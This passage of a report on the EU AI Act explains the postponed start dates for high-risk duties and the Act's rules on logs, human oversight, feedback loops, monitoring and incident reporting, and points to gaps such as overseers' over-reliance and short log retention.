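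The duties have not yet started. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
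|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Systems must record relevant events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. | Exactly which events to record, except for remote biometric identification |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of over-reliance, overrule its output and stop it. Organisations must assign competent people to the job. | How many errors overseers should catch, and how much time they should have |
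| Feedback loops (Article 15) | Developers of systems that keep learning after release must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later input. | How to do this, and what to do about models that change outcomes without learning from them |
| Monitoring after release (Articles 26 and 72) | Organisations must monitor the system and inform its provider where relevant. Providers must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. | Whether anyone measures how well people perform without the AI |

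Gaube and colleagues explain that the oversight duty is meant to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. But Article 14 mainly covers what overseers must be able to do, which does not guarantee that they will do it. The bank's reviewers were free to reject any suggestion, yet they accepted four out of five wrong ones. A company could give its staff a stop button and a warning about over-reliance without testing whether they notice errors.

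The minimum period for keeping logs is also short for detecting a slow decline. An organisation that deletes its logs after six months cannot use them to compare this year's reviewers with last year's. It would have to keep at least a sample of the logs for longer, along with the AI's original output and people's corrections, though data protection law may limit how long it can keep personal details.

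The wording on feedback loops fits a hospital model that learns continuously from its own patients. It fits less well if the model never changes but staff distort its accuracy record by acting on its alerts. The general duty to monitor performance would apply, but the Act does not require the hospital to record whether staff acted on each alert.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to a person's health, usually within 15 days and sooner after a death. If an AI system's errors triple and radiologists catch the extra ones in time, the decline alone is unlikely to count as a serious incident. The provider would then learn of it only through routine monitoring, and only if the hospital had counted the corrections.
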